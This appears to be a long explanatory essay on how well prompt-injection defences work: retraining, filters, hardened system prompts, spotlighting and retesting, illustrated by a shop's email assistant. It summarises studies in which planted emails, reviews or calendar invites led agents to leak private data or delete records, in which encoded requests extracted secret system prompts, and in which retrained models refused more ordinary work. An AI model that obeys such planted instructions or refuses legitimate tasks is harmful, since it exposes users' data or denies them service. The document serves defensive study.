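Their definition of the attacker's aim shows why they would not be satisfied with stopping a recorded attack. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the text *x* that maximises

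E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

where *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private data and *M*(*u*, *d*, *x*) is what the model produces after reading all three. *A* equals 1 if that output contains a correctly formed command that sends *d* to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the requests and data that the attacker might meet, since the attacker cannot see them beforehand. Shi and colleagues worry most about a text that scores well across many users, because an attacker can write it once and send it to thousands.

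A red-team finding is one text *x* that worked with a particular *u* and *d*. If a patch stops only that *x*, another text may work just as well, leaving the maximum almost unchanged. Retraining is meant to lower the maximum. But nobody can search every possible text, so a developer can show only that the best attacks it knows of now succeed less often. Shi and colleagues accept this, and say that adversarial training is clearly insufficient on its own.

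OpenAI also doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It uses the attacks it discovers to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards outside the model. It also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them, which is a form of containment. Even the companies best placed to rely on retraining combine it with other defenses.

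### What retraining offers an operator

OpenAI controls both Atlas and the model inside it, so the shop can only report its finding, perhaps as one of many that OpenAI receives. If OpenAI does act, the improvement comes with a later model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the gains from training on machine-made attacks relative to a model four months older. Four months is a long time for an assistant to keep sending order data to strangers.

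A better model may not fix another company's application. The attacking model in that post also broke a vending-machine agent built by Andon Labs. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and the response was to test new safeguards for that agent. The shop is in much the same position as Andon Labs.

Reporting the malicious email to the supplier is still worthwhile, because it takes the shop little effort and may protect other operators who don't know they have the same weakness. But that same day, the shop should also restrict where the assistant can send order data, without relying on any later improvement in the model.

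### Leaving the finding alone

Schulhoff organised HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain," he writes. He argues that developers can be almost certain a bug in ordinary code is gone once they fix it, but almost certain a problem in a model remains after they patch it. He puts both at 99.99 per cent, which is for emphasis and not a measurement. His example is Perplexity's Comet browser, where a prompt injection still worked after the company said it had patched it, and again after a second patch.

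Much of his essay is about how security companies sell filters. In his account of a typical sale, which he calls somewhat speculative, the head of security at a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and asks a vendor for help. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's models and returns with alarming outputs, such as hate speech or bad advice to customers. It then offers a filter that it says will catch almost every attack, and the company signs a large contract.

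Schulhoff objects that a red-teaming tool used to sell a filter would have found successful attacks at any company. Every current language model of the usual design is open to such attacks, so a customer learns nothing about its own situation from a list of them. This is a good argument against buying a filter because of an alarming demonstration, but it applies much less to findings that depend on how a particular application works. For example, getting a shop's assistant to produce insults only confirms a general fact about language models, while getting it to reveal another customer's order exposes a fault that another shop's assistant may not have.

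He also thinks the filter will not do what the vendor promises. He argues that vendors tend to test filters on fixed lists of attacks written to defeat other models, which makes the filters look better than they are. In his own contests, filters delayed people but did not deter them. Those people had come to break a filter, though, and a bored customer who wants the shop's assistant to swear may give up much sooner.

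Schulhoff's argument from the number of possible prompts is weaker. He puts that number, for a model like GPT-5, at a one followed by a million zeros, so a filter that stopped 99 per cent of attacks could still leave more than anyone could test. But most of those prompts are gibberish, and the number that remain does not show how long an attacker would need to find one that works. A reader commenting on the essay makes a better point by comparing attacks to confidence tricks. The number of possible lies is also enormous, yet a person who has caught someone lying three times becomes harder to fool.

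Whatever filters can do, Schulhoff believes that most operators have little to protect. The table gives his view of four kinds of application.

| Application | What he thinks is at stake | What he would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no tools or databases | Very little, since the user could get the same text from another model | Leave jailbreaks alone |
| Chatbot that retrieves documents or customer data | Nothing, if each user can retrieve only what that user may see | Set the data permissions properly |
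| Agent that writes and runs code | Nothing, if the code runs in isolation without outside data | Isolate the code |
| Agent that reads and sends email | A massive leak of private email | Restrict permissions to what the task needs |

Schulhoff says that attacks are no concern in 99 per cent of cases, but he gives no count. The second row understates the risk, because NVIDIA's red team often found that too many people could add text to the documents an application retrieves. In such an application, correct reading permissions would not stop an outsider from planting false information for other users. The shop's assistant belongs in the last row, where Schulhoff does see real danger.

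Even an operator in the first row may need to protect its reputation. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to use foul language, according to an *Economist* passage that Willison reproduces. *The Economist* called the abuse annoying rather than costly. How much embarrassment a company can tolerate is a business decision. Schulhoff might say that DPD overreacted, but a security expert has no special authority over that decision.

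His recommendations are less drastic than his title. He wants companies to red-team the systems they deploy, focusing entirely on where the model connects to other software, because missing permissions and unprotected code do harm there. He sees some use in narrow filters for specific behaviour, such as keeping a chatbot from discussing competitors. He also accepts that Perplexity could fix its browser by removing many of its features. In effect, he advises companies to repair the software and leave the model alone. The shop could follow that advice and still act on three of its five findings: the order lookup, the password and the leak by email. His argument does not cover the invented refund policy, because he does not count false answers as a security problem.

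Schulhoff sells red-teaming engagements, courses and advice on AI security, so he has a reason to prefer experts to filters, just as filter vendors have a reason to prefer filters. He tells readers that they need someone who truly understands the subject, and his essay ends with an advertisement for his course. But he also advises most people to stop researching new attacks, which is surprising advice from the host of an attack contest.

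### The charge of security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red-teaming, as public documents define it, verges on "security theater" (measures that reassure people without protecting them) when it is presented as a cure for every possible risk. People sometimes use that phrase to dismiss red-teaming altogether, but the paper's claim is narrower. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues allow that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

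They surveyed the research literature and studied six red-teaming exercises they knew of through reports and news stories, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises differed in their aims, methods and testers. In half of the cases, the organisers published no examples of what had gone wrong. The six cases were chosen because they were public, so they cannot represent the field. Guidance has also improved since then, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide and OWASP's draft manual now cover some of what was missing.

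Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same type of failure because it was easy to produce, and did not explore harder ones. A list of findings therefore partly reflects what was easy to find. If the shop's testers had a single afternoon and found that the assistant swears readily, their report might contain ten insults and no mention of the order lookup. The shop could then fix everything in the report while the order lookup still showed customers one another's orders.

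This argument supports better testing and some suspicion when reading a report, but not ignoring the findings. Feffer and colleagues themselves propose a list of questions for anyone running a red-teaming exercise. The last ones cover what will be done about the risks, who is responsible for doing it, how anyone will judge whether it worked, and how those responsible will be held accountable. An operator that could answer these questions would already have an owner and a test for each fix.

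### Whether it helps to make attacks harder

The main reply to Schulhoff is that a fix can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually gets past it. Shi and colleagues say that formal guarantees exist only for small models in artificial settings, so defences for real models mostly work by making attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI describes its own goal similarly.

How much that helps depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a fix cuts the success rate of malicious emails sent to the shop from 14 per cent to 1 per cent. If the shop notices suspicious emails and blocks the sender after three, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 36 per cent to 3 per cent. If nobody is watching and the attacker can send 300, the assistant will almost certainly leak with or without the fix. Willison's failing grade is therefore fair when nobody is watching but too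 harsh when the shop blocks senders, although an attacker who can keep changing addresses may get around the block. The effort of finding a text that works also deters attackers less if, as Shi and colleagues fear, the same text then works on thousands of users.

Schulhoff's claim that there is little to lose does not hold for the developer of a model that can produce dangerous information. A shop with a chatbot can say that a customer who wants instructions for a weapon could ask another company's model. The developer of that model cannot say this, and neither can an operator that gives its chatbot hazardous material unavailable elsewhere. Schulhoff agrees that only developers can prevent their models from producing harmful information, and he sees some use in their testing for the worst a model can do.

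He adds that preventing jailbreaks is easier than protecting agents. A developer can tell a model never to discuss bombs, but an email assistant must send messages in some situations and not in others. If he is right, it makes sense to keep patching jailbreaks where the forbidden subject is clear and the harm is grave, and to rely more on permission limits where the assistant has legitimate reasons to perform the same kind of action every day.

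### The points still in dispute

None of these people expects anyone to build a model that cannot be deceived. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say so plainly, though they have the most to gain from claiming otherwise. Safeguards outside the model also have wide support when the model can reach private data or take actions. Evidence could settle the remaining disagreements, at least in part.

1. Do fixes generalise? OpenAI expects training on strong attacks to help against others like them. Schulhoff expects attackers to get round any filter, and sees no defence for models that looks really promising. A permission limit depends less on the answer, because it does not have to recognise the attack. Testing this requires people who attack the repaired system and revise their attacks as they go.
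2. What does each type of fix achieve, and what does it cost? For Willison, a filter that misses one attack in a hundred has failed, while the model developers would count it as progress. Permission limits have a price as well. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data, and the company's own security chief says that it is not meant for everyone because it takes away some functions. Schulhoff doubts that most engineering teams could manage very detailed permissions, but he has since withdrawn his description of CaMeL, the design he was criticising.
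3. Do incidents fall after operators make these fixes? OWASP attributes the scarcity of recorded prompt injections to the effort that defenders put in, as Invicti reports. Schulhoff puts the lack of serious harm down partly to agents that are still few and not very capable. If OWASP is right, operators who relax will see more incidents. If Schulhoff is right, the number will rise as agents spread, even among operators who patch everything, so a count of incidents means little without some idea of how many agents are in use and what they are able to do.

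## Whether a fix stops attacks the red team did not try

Suppose the shop has added a filter to stop its assistant from obeying instructions hidden in customers' email. To test the filter, the shop can replay the malicious email that the red team recorded, send reworded versions that use the same technique, or tell a tester exactly how the filter works and ask for a new attack.

These tests can produce very different results. A filter that looks for one sentence from the recorded email will block every replay but miss the attack once somebody rewrites that sentence. If the filter recognises the technique in any wording, it will catch the rewritten versions too, but a tester who knows which technique it detects will use a different one.

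A real attacker may not know how the filter works, but can still learn from what gets through. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who keeps revising the attack after seeing how the target responds. A determined attacker may be adaptive in both senses, so it matters which kind a test included.

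A fix can seem more effective than it is. Schulhoff says the two Comet patches failed, and a researcher claimed to have broken the Claude Code safeguard after it passed Anthropic's test. OpenAI cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### How extra tries change the result

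If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 per cent and *k* is 100, that chance is about 63 per cent. Much lower rates can still matter when an attacker can easily make many tries. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05 per cent of the direct prompt injections written by the company's attacking model. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and about a 50 per cent chance in 1,400.

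Real attempts are not independent, partly because attackers learn from their failures. OpenAI compared an attacking model making separate attempts with the same model seeing what each attempt did and revising the next. With the same number of attempts, the model broke more tasks when it revised, and the advantage grew as the number rose. The formula therefore underestimates an attacker who can watch the target and adjust.

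It can also overestimate the attacker, because an average hides differences between targets. Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 100 different tasks and finds that attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on average. The success rate might be 1 per cent on every task, in which case an attacker who makes 100 tries at any one of them has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Or attacks might always succeed on one task and never on the other 99. An attacker who picks one task at random and keeps trying it then has a 1 per cent chance however many tries he makes, but one who knows the weak task will succeed on the first try. The shop needs to keep the results for each task, because both cases give the same average.

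More replays will not settle how the filter handles new attacks either, since they say nothing about a technique that the testers never tried.

### When a larger collection of attacks does not help

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to collect as many known ones as possible and retrain the model on them. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a safer model.

They ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each tool trains a language model to write injections and rewards it when one works. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith hijacked 68.75 per cent at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

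The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training either copy. One method uses prewritten text. The other two have a language model revise the injection after each failure, for up to about 250 tries per task. The test used 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. In the worst of the three results for each copy, attackers hijacked 19 of the 40 tasks on the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 on the other copy.

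They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, and with a second way of retraining. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to contaminated data as it had to clean data. The table shows the most tasks, out of 40, that attackers hijacked. Its last column covers the attacks that PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, collected.

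| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but only the first gap is large. The others are gaps of only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. On Llama the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so that half of the experiment is weak evidence on whether a larger collection helps.

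The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates would therefore probably be lower on an ordinary mix of tasks. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks do not necessarily make a model safer, but it is too small to show that they usually make it less safe.

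### Rewordings of a few techniques

He and his colleagues think the attack tools got stuck repeating the same techniques. Once a tool finds a technique that works, reusing it on the next task is the easiest way to earn more reward. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so a tool can satisfy them by changing the wording. A model retrained on these attacks may see thousands of them and learn to resist only a few techniques.

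To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then reduced thousands of descriptions statistically to a short list of recurring techniques. Another language model graded how well that list explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool keeps finding new techniques, the grade should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run.

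PIPETTE changes what the attack tool earns. Besides the usual reward for success, it pays a bonus of

*S* × (1 − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the grade for how fully the known techniques explain it. A working attack that only rewords an old one has an *E* close to 1 and earns almost no bonus. An attack that fails earns none, however original it is. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of techniques at regular intervals, so a new technique stops paying once the list includes it.

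With this bonus, the grade on Qwen3-4B rose to about 0.6. This increase is weaker evidence than the hijacked tasks in the table, because PIPETTE's bonus depends on the same kind of grade. But the table supports the same conclusion, since PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in all four setups.

PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Its size also means that the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of variety and size, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks. Their explanation is still the most plausible, because size alone would not explain why PISmith did worse than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B.

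A red-team vendor that lists 3,000 successful injections may have found only three techniques, and the number of techniques is a better guide to what the shop has yet to test. Before the shop chooses a fix, it would help if testers grouped their attacks by technique and held one whole technique back for the retest.

### Resisting attacks without refusing work

A model can also resist injections by doing less. An agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious will never send order data to a stranger, but it won't answer the customer either. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before retraining and 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. Some of the good security results in the table may therefore come from a model that has become much less useful.

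PIPETTE has its own retraining method to avoid this. It teaches the model to check, before it acts, whether the data it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves something the user asked for. The training also scores individual words by comparing how likely the model would be to produce each one if told to ignore the injected text and if told to obey it. It favours words that are more likely in the first case. The model can then learn which part of its answer went wrong, which it could not learn from a single score for the whole task.

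After retraining with the full system, Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about its original level. Prewritten attacks succeeded on less than 0.5 per cent of attacked tasks, on average, for both models.

Attackers that revised their text did better than those that used prewritten text. They hijacked up to 4 of the 40 hard tasks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, down from 37 before retraining. The difference between prewritten and revised attacks was greater for an older defence, SecOPD. He and colleagues say earlier studies found almost no successful prewritten attacks against defences of this kind. But an attacker that could revise its text hijacked 12 of the 40 tasks on a model protected by SecOPD, compared with 2 on the same model protected by PIPETTE.

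These results do not include the hardest test of PIPETTE. The attackers could watch what the agent did but were not told how it had been trained, although the researchers assume a real attacker would know the defence. A small language model also wrote the attacks. An attacker with a stronger model who designed attacks around PIPETTE's two checks might do considerably better.

### Training on attacks at a larger scale

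OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-Red, the attacking model it uses to train and test its products. In early experiments, GPT-Red's predecessors trained against a single defending model and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defending models with different weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine models did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

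Two groups using different methods saw the same narrowing, which makes He and colleagues' account more credible. One group rewarded new techniques directly and the other varied the target, so their work also suggests two remedies.

After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model of four months earlier. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacks, because the two models differ in other ways and the older one had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The ratio also does not show how often attacks still succeed. A sixfold drop could take the failure rate from 60 to 10 per cent, in which case an attacker with 100 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once, or from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent, in which case the attacker would have about a 10 per cent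 chance.

The tests on withheld material better show whether the training generalises. OpenAI divided GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld some sets of tasks from training, including all those in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 per cent in the best of them. So training helped against attacks and tasks the model had not seen, but the failure rates were at least 11 per cent, far above the 0.05 per cent that OpenAI reports for direct injections.

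OpenAI also uses GPT-Red both to train the model and as the main way to test it. A model trained on one attacker's attacks may learn to resist that attacker, including its newer attacks, but remain vulnerable to someone who thinks differently. OpenAI accepts that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed. An independent team that knew how OpenAI had trained the model would provide a stronger test.

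GPT-Red shows how much a red-team result depends on the attacker. OpenAI reports that in a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human contestants. An operator relying on the human results would have thought most of those scenarios were safe.

### Filters that learn from a few examples

The shop cannot retrain its supplier's model, but it may be able to retrain a filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this each time a new jailbreak appears. After someone notices a successful attack, a language model writes many variants of it for different forbidden requests, and the filter trains on these variants together with harmless messages.

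The researchers tested this with six jailbreak techniques on three models, giving the system one successful example of each technique. The best version, which retrained the language model that filters inputs, cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered forms of each technique, which the filter never saw in training, by a factor of more than 15.

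Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the filter trained only on copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time across both tests. With 1,000 attempted variants per technique, the rate fell to about 1.3 per cent. One good example can therefore be enough to start defending against a whole class of attacks, if the operator generates variants of it before training.

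Another method in the experiment had a language model write rules that match patterns in the text. These rules also worked well against familiar techniques, cutting attack success more than fifteenfold after one example. But they lost much more of their effect against the altered techniques than the retrained filter did. A team that tested only familiar techniques could easily have chosen the rules, which are simpler, without noticing this difference.

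Peng and colleagues prepared the altered techniques in advance, so their test did not include attackers who had studied the retrained filter. They warn that an attacker who knows about rapid response may find ways around it. The approach also needs somebody to notice the first successful attack. It suits failures that do little harm individually, such as a chatbot's insults, much better than an email that leaks a customer's data, because the leak has already happened by the time the filter is retrained on it.

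*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a system that automates the whole process. The system starts without any rules. One language model judges every answer before the user sees it and blocks harmful ones. Whenever it blocks an answer, a second language model writes a rule to stop similar requests earlier. The rule takes effect without anyone approving it, though a person can review it and switch it off later.

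Slater let the system learn from 260 harmful requests, froze the resulting 159 rules and tried another 260 requests. The rules stopped 178 of them, the judge caught 81 of the remaining 82, and one got through. The overall attack success rate of 0.38 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how well the rules generalised, because it includes the requests that only the judge caught. Only 45 of the 159 rules matched any of the new requests, so most had no effect beyond the examples that produced them.

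Even 178 of 260 may overstate how well the rules work, because both groups of requests came from the same collection of plain, single-message demands for harmful material. Slater did not test disguised requests, longer conversations or indirect prompt injection. The result shows that the rules can catch similar requests, but not how well they would work against a person trying to get past them.

Attackers can also corrupt such a loop by feeding it poisoned examples, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rapid Poison*. An operator should therefore retest a filter after it updates itself, even if no person has changed anything.

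### Attacks collected from other models

An operator does not have to invent every test, because contests and public collections contain many attacks that worked against other systems. How much the operator learns from them depends on which model they were written for.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

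The analysts then tried the successful attacks on other models. Some families of attack worked across many models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. CAISI does not give the rates, so the size of this effect is unclear.

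If the shop's supplier replaces the model with a more resistant one, the attacks that the red team recorded against the old model will probably fail. The shop may conclude that it no longer needs its other fixes, but it will have learned only that attacks on a weaker model do not work on a stronger one. The old attacks are a much better test if the new model is less resistant.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks from the contest, after a person corrected one grading error. The contestants wrote those attacks for earlier models. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, and just under 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI notes that this test left out the protections around the model, so a complete product should do better. Even so, the result on new attacks is more informative about what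 a capable attacker could do than the result on the contest attacks.

### What to retest before closing a finding

The retest should match what the fix is meant to do. If the shop has made its software send replies only to the address on the order, testers can bypass the model and call the sending function directly with a stranger's address, as though somebody had already deceived the assistant completely. They then check that the software blocks the message. They should also look for other ways to send a message. As with the order lookup, a few trials of each are enough.

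A reworded prompt, a filter or a retrained model needs a longer retest, because each of these only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Before the shop closes such a finding, it should have results for four things:

1. The recorded attack, repeated often enough to support the success rate that the shop wants to claim. This mainly catches a fix that somebody forgot to switch on or that never worked.
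2. Variants that played no part in making the fix. A language model can write most of them, as in rapid response, but some should use a technique that the fix has not met. If the shop adjusts the filter after seeing the results, it needs fresh variants for the next round.
3. New attacks by someone who knows what the shop changed and can revise each attempt. The report should state how many tries the attacker had on each task and how many tasks fell, because "no successful attacks" means little without the number of tries.
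4. Ordinary work with no attack present, compared with the assistant's performance before the fix. Otherwise the shop may mistake an assistant that does less for one that resists attacks.

A small company can run a smaller version of this test. A four-billion-parameter model, which runs on a good desktop computer, produced the revised attacks against PIPETTE. The company might choose ten tasks that would do real harm if they failed, allow 100 tries at each, and have someone who didn't write the fix run the test. It should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or when someone substantially rewrites the system prompt.

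A good result does not always justify closing the finding. The shop can reasonably record the rate, accept it and close the finding if the assistant swears at one tester after 80 tries. But if a hidden instruction extracts a customer's order after 80 tries, the shop should leave the finding open until something outside the model prevents the leak, because an attacker can send 80 emails in a minute.

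## What changes to the system prompt achieve

Rewording the system prompt is the quickest fix available to the shop. Someone edits a few sentences, and the change applies from the next email the assistant processes. The supplier doesn't have to retrain its model, and the shop doesn't have to change the payment system. How well the new instructions work depends heavily on the model and on whether the attacker has prepared for them.

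### How hardening is meant to work

Suppose the shop's original prompt only asks the assistant to be polite and to deal with orders and refunds. To harden it, the shop could do four things:

- State the scope. The assistant answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and nothing else.
- List the allowed values. A refund needs one of three reasons: damaged, wrong item or never delivered. Comparing a customer's reason with a short list is easier than judging whether a story deserves a refund.
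- Give a fixed refusal. The assistant answers every other request with the same sentence. That leaves a customer less to argue with, and ordinary code can recognise the sentence and pass the email to a member of staff.
- Mark outside text as data. The software puts markers around the customer's email, and the prompt tells the model never to follow instructions that appear between them.

These rules read like program code, but no program enforces them. If the shop's software checked each refund reason against the list, it would always reject any reason not on it. The model instead processes the list as text, along with the email. Training makes the model favor the system prompt over the email, but a cleverly worded email may still get a refund for an unlisted reason.

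### A hardened prompt in a test application

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket website to see how far a prompt can protect a badly designed application. The site's assistant has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the contents. The tool runs on the website's own server, so it can reach an administrative interface that outsiders cannot. That interface gives access to users' personal records and commands for deleting them. The researchers deliberately left out any check on which addresses the tool may fetch.

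In four direct attacks, the attacker typed a request into the chat. In an indirect attack, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the concert. The table shows how many of ten tries succeeded against each model in April 2026. The first five result columns are for the original prompt.

| Model | Find internal services | Read user records | Delete data | Change data unseen | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
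|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a few lines of text, the hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to give a fixed refusal for anything else. With that prompt, every direct attack failed on every model, including Llama, on which all 40 direct attacks had previously succeeded.

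The true success rates may not be zero, though. If the tries were independent, ten failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. But the researchers made all ten in a single conversation, where one refusal can influence the next. Claude Opus 4.6 began one series with long explanations and ended it with refusals of little more than a word. The researchers also did not refine their requests to get past refusals.

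Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rewrote the planted review to get past the new rules, and the hardened prompt gave mixed results against it. Successful attacks on GPT-oss fell from five to none, while those on Llama rose from six to ten. They conclude that hardening amplified the attack on Llama, but the review had also changed between the two tests, so the second version may have been more persuasive. Either way, Llama fetched an address that was not on the list of permitted addresses it had been given.

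The zeros for the planted review may also leave out some failures. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant fetched the records and repeated them to the user, so an assistant that fetched them without repeating them would have passed. If the planted instruction had been to delete a user, following it would have caused harm even if the assistant told the user nothing.

In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment, the system prompt was not enough for one of the seven models. They also recommend controls in the application and the network, but they tested neither, so how well these would work in practice is unknown. The application would accept only an event's name from the model, check it, and build the address itself. The network would block the assistant's requests to internal addresses. Like other forms of containment, these controls don't depend on how the model behaves, so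 Llama would be unable to reach the user records even if it acted on everything in the planted review.

### The record of spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tried to make the boundary between instructions and data more visible to the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, they placed attacks in 1,000 documents and asked GPT models from 2023 to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. An instruction to ignore any commands in the document had almost no effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which obeyed the attack in more than half of the documents. Adding markers at the start and end of the document roughly halved that rate.

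Two stronger versions of spotlighting change the document itself. One puts a special character between all the words to mark where every part of the document came from. In summarization, this reduced successful attacks to 3.1 per cent of documents. The other encodes the whole document in a format such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. This reduced the rate to zero. Encoding, unlike the special character, made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at ordinary language tasks, and Hines and colleagues recommend it only for the most capable models.

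However, all 1,000 documents contained variations on one simple attack, which nobody revised in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that spotlighting and a related method, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of attacks adapted to the defence.

Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0 were almost as discouraging. Shi and colleagues found that spotlighting and two other defences that alter the text the model reads were only marginally successful. A fourth defence, a plain warning not to reveal the user's private information, did much better. It was placed after the outside text, just before the model answered. A similar explanation of prompt injection, placed before the outside text, had done little.

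In one scenario, the attacker used a calendar invitation to steal a passport number. The strongest attack method succeeded in every test conversation against an undefended Gemini 2.0. When the model had the warning, the method succeeded in 10.8 per cent, even though it had been revised to counter the warning. Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks, leaked the number in 94.6 per cent of conversations without the warning and 6.2 per cent with it. On this test, one well-placed paragraph of warning prevented far more leaks than the training did.

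The researchers suspect that the warning suits their simple test, where the attacker needs only one action from the model, and that it may do worse against longer attacks. It could also obstruct a user who wants to share private details with someone trustworthy. A theft rate of 6.2 per cent is also still high, since an attacker who sent the same text to 1,000 such users could expect to steal data from about 62 of them. The shop might well add a warning after each customer's email, but it should not treat the warning as enough protection to let the assistant send order data to strangers.

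Marking outside text is better suited to accidents than to deliberate attacks. Hines and colleagues point out that a model may act on an instruction meant for a human reader. For example, a customer might forward a courier's message that says "please confirm the new address", and the assistant might take this as a request to change the address on the order. Nobody is trying to defeat the markers here, so the low rates from the fixed tests are a fairer guide.

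### Keeping the system prompt confidential

Developers can also use the system prompt to tell the model to keep the prompt secret. For *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing keys, internal policies and similar secrets. They kept the 46 that the models consistently refused to reveal when asked directly, then tried disguised versions of the request.

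A reasoning model produced the hardened versions by rewriting each prompt once, before deployment. It added explicit rules against revealing any part of the secret, described which requests to refuse, and stated that confidentiality overrides whatever the user asks. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked, both on average across the 13 forms of request for which the researchers report separate results and for whichever form caused the most leaks.

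| Model | Average before | Average after | Best request before | Best request after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 15% | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 13% | 87% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 27% | 3% | 63% | 13% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 50% | 41% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 48% | 5% | 76% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 53% | 14% | 83% | 57% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 29% | 5% | 59% | 29% |

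Hardening helped every model on average, and several of them a great deal. But for a password, the last column is what matters, because an attacker can try all 13 forms and needs only one to work. Even Gemini, the best of the seven models, leaked 13 per cent of its prompts when all 13 forms were tried.

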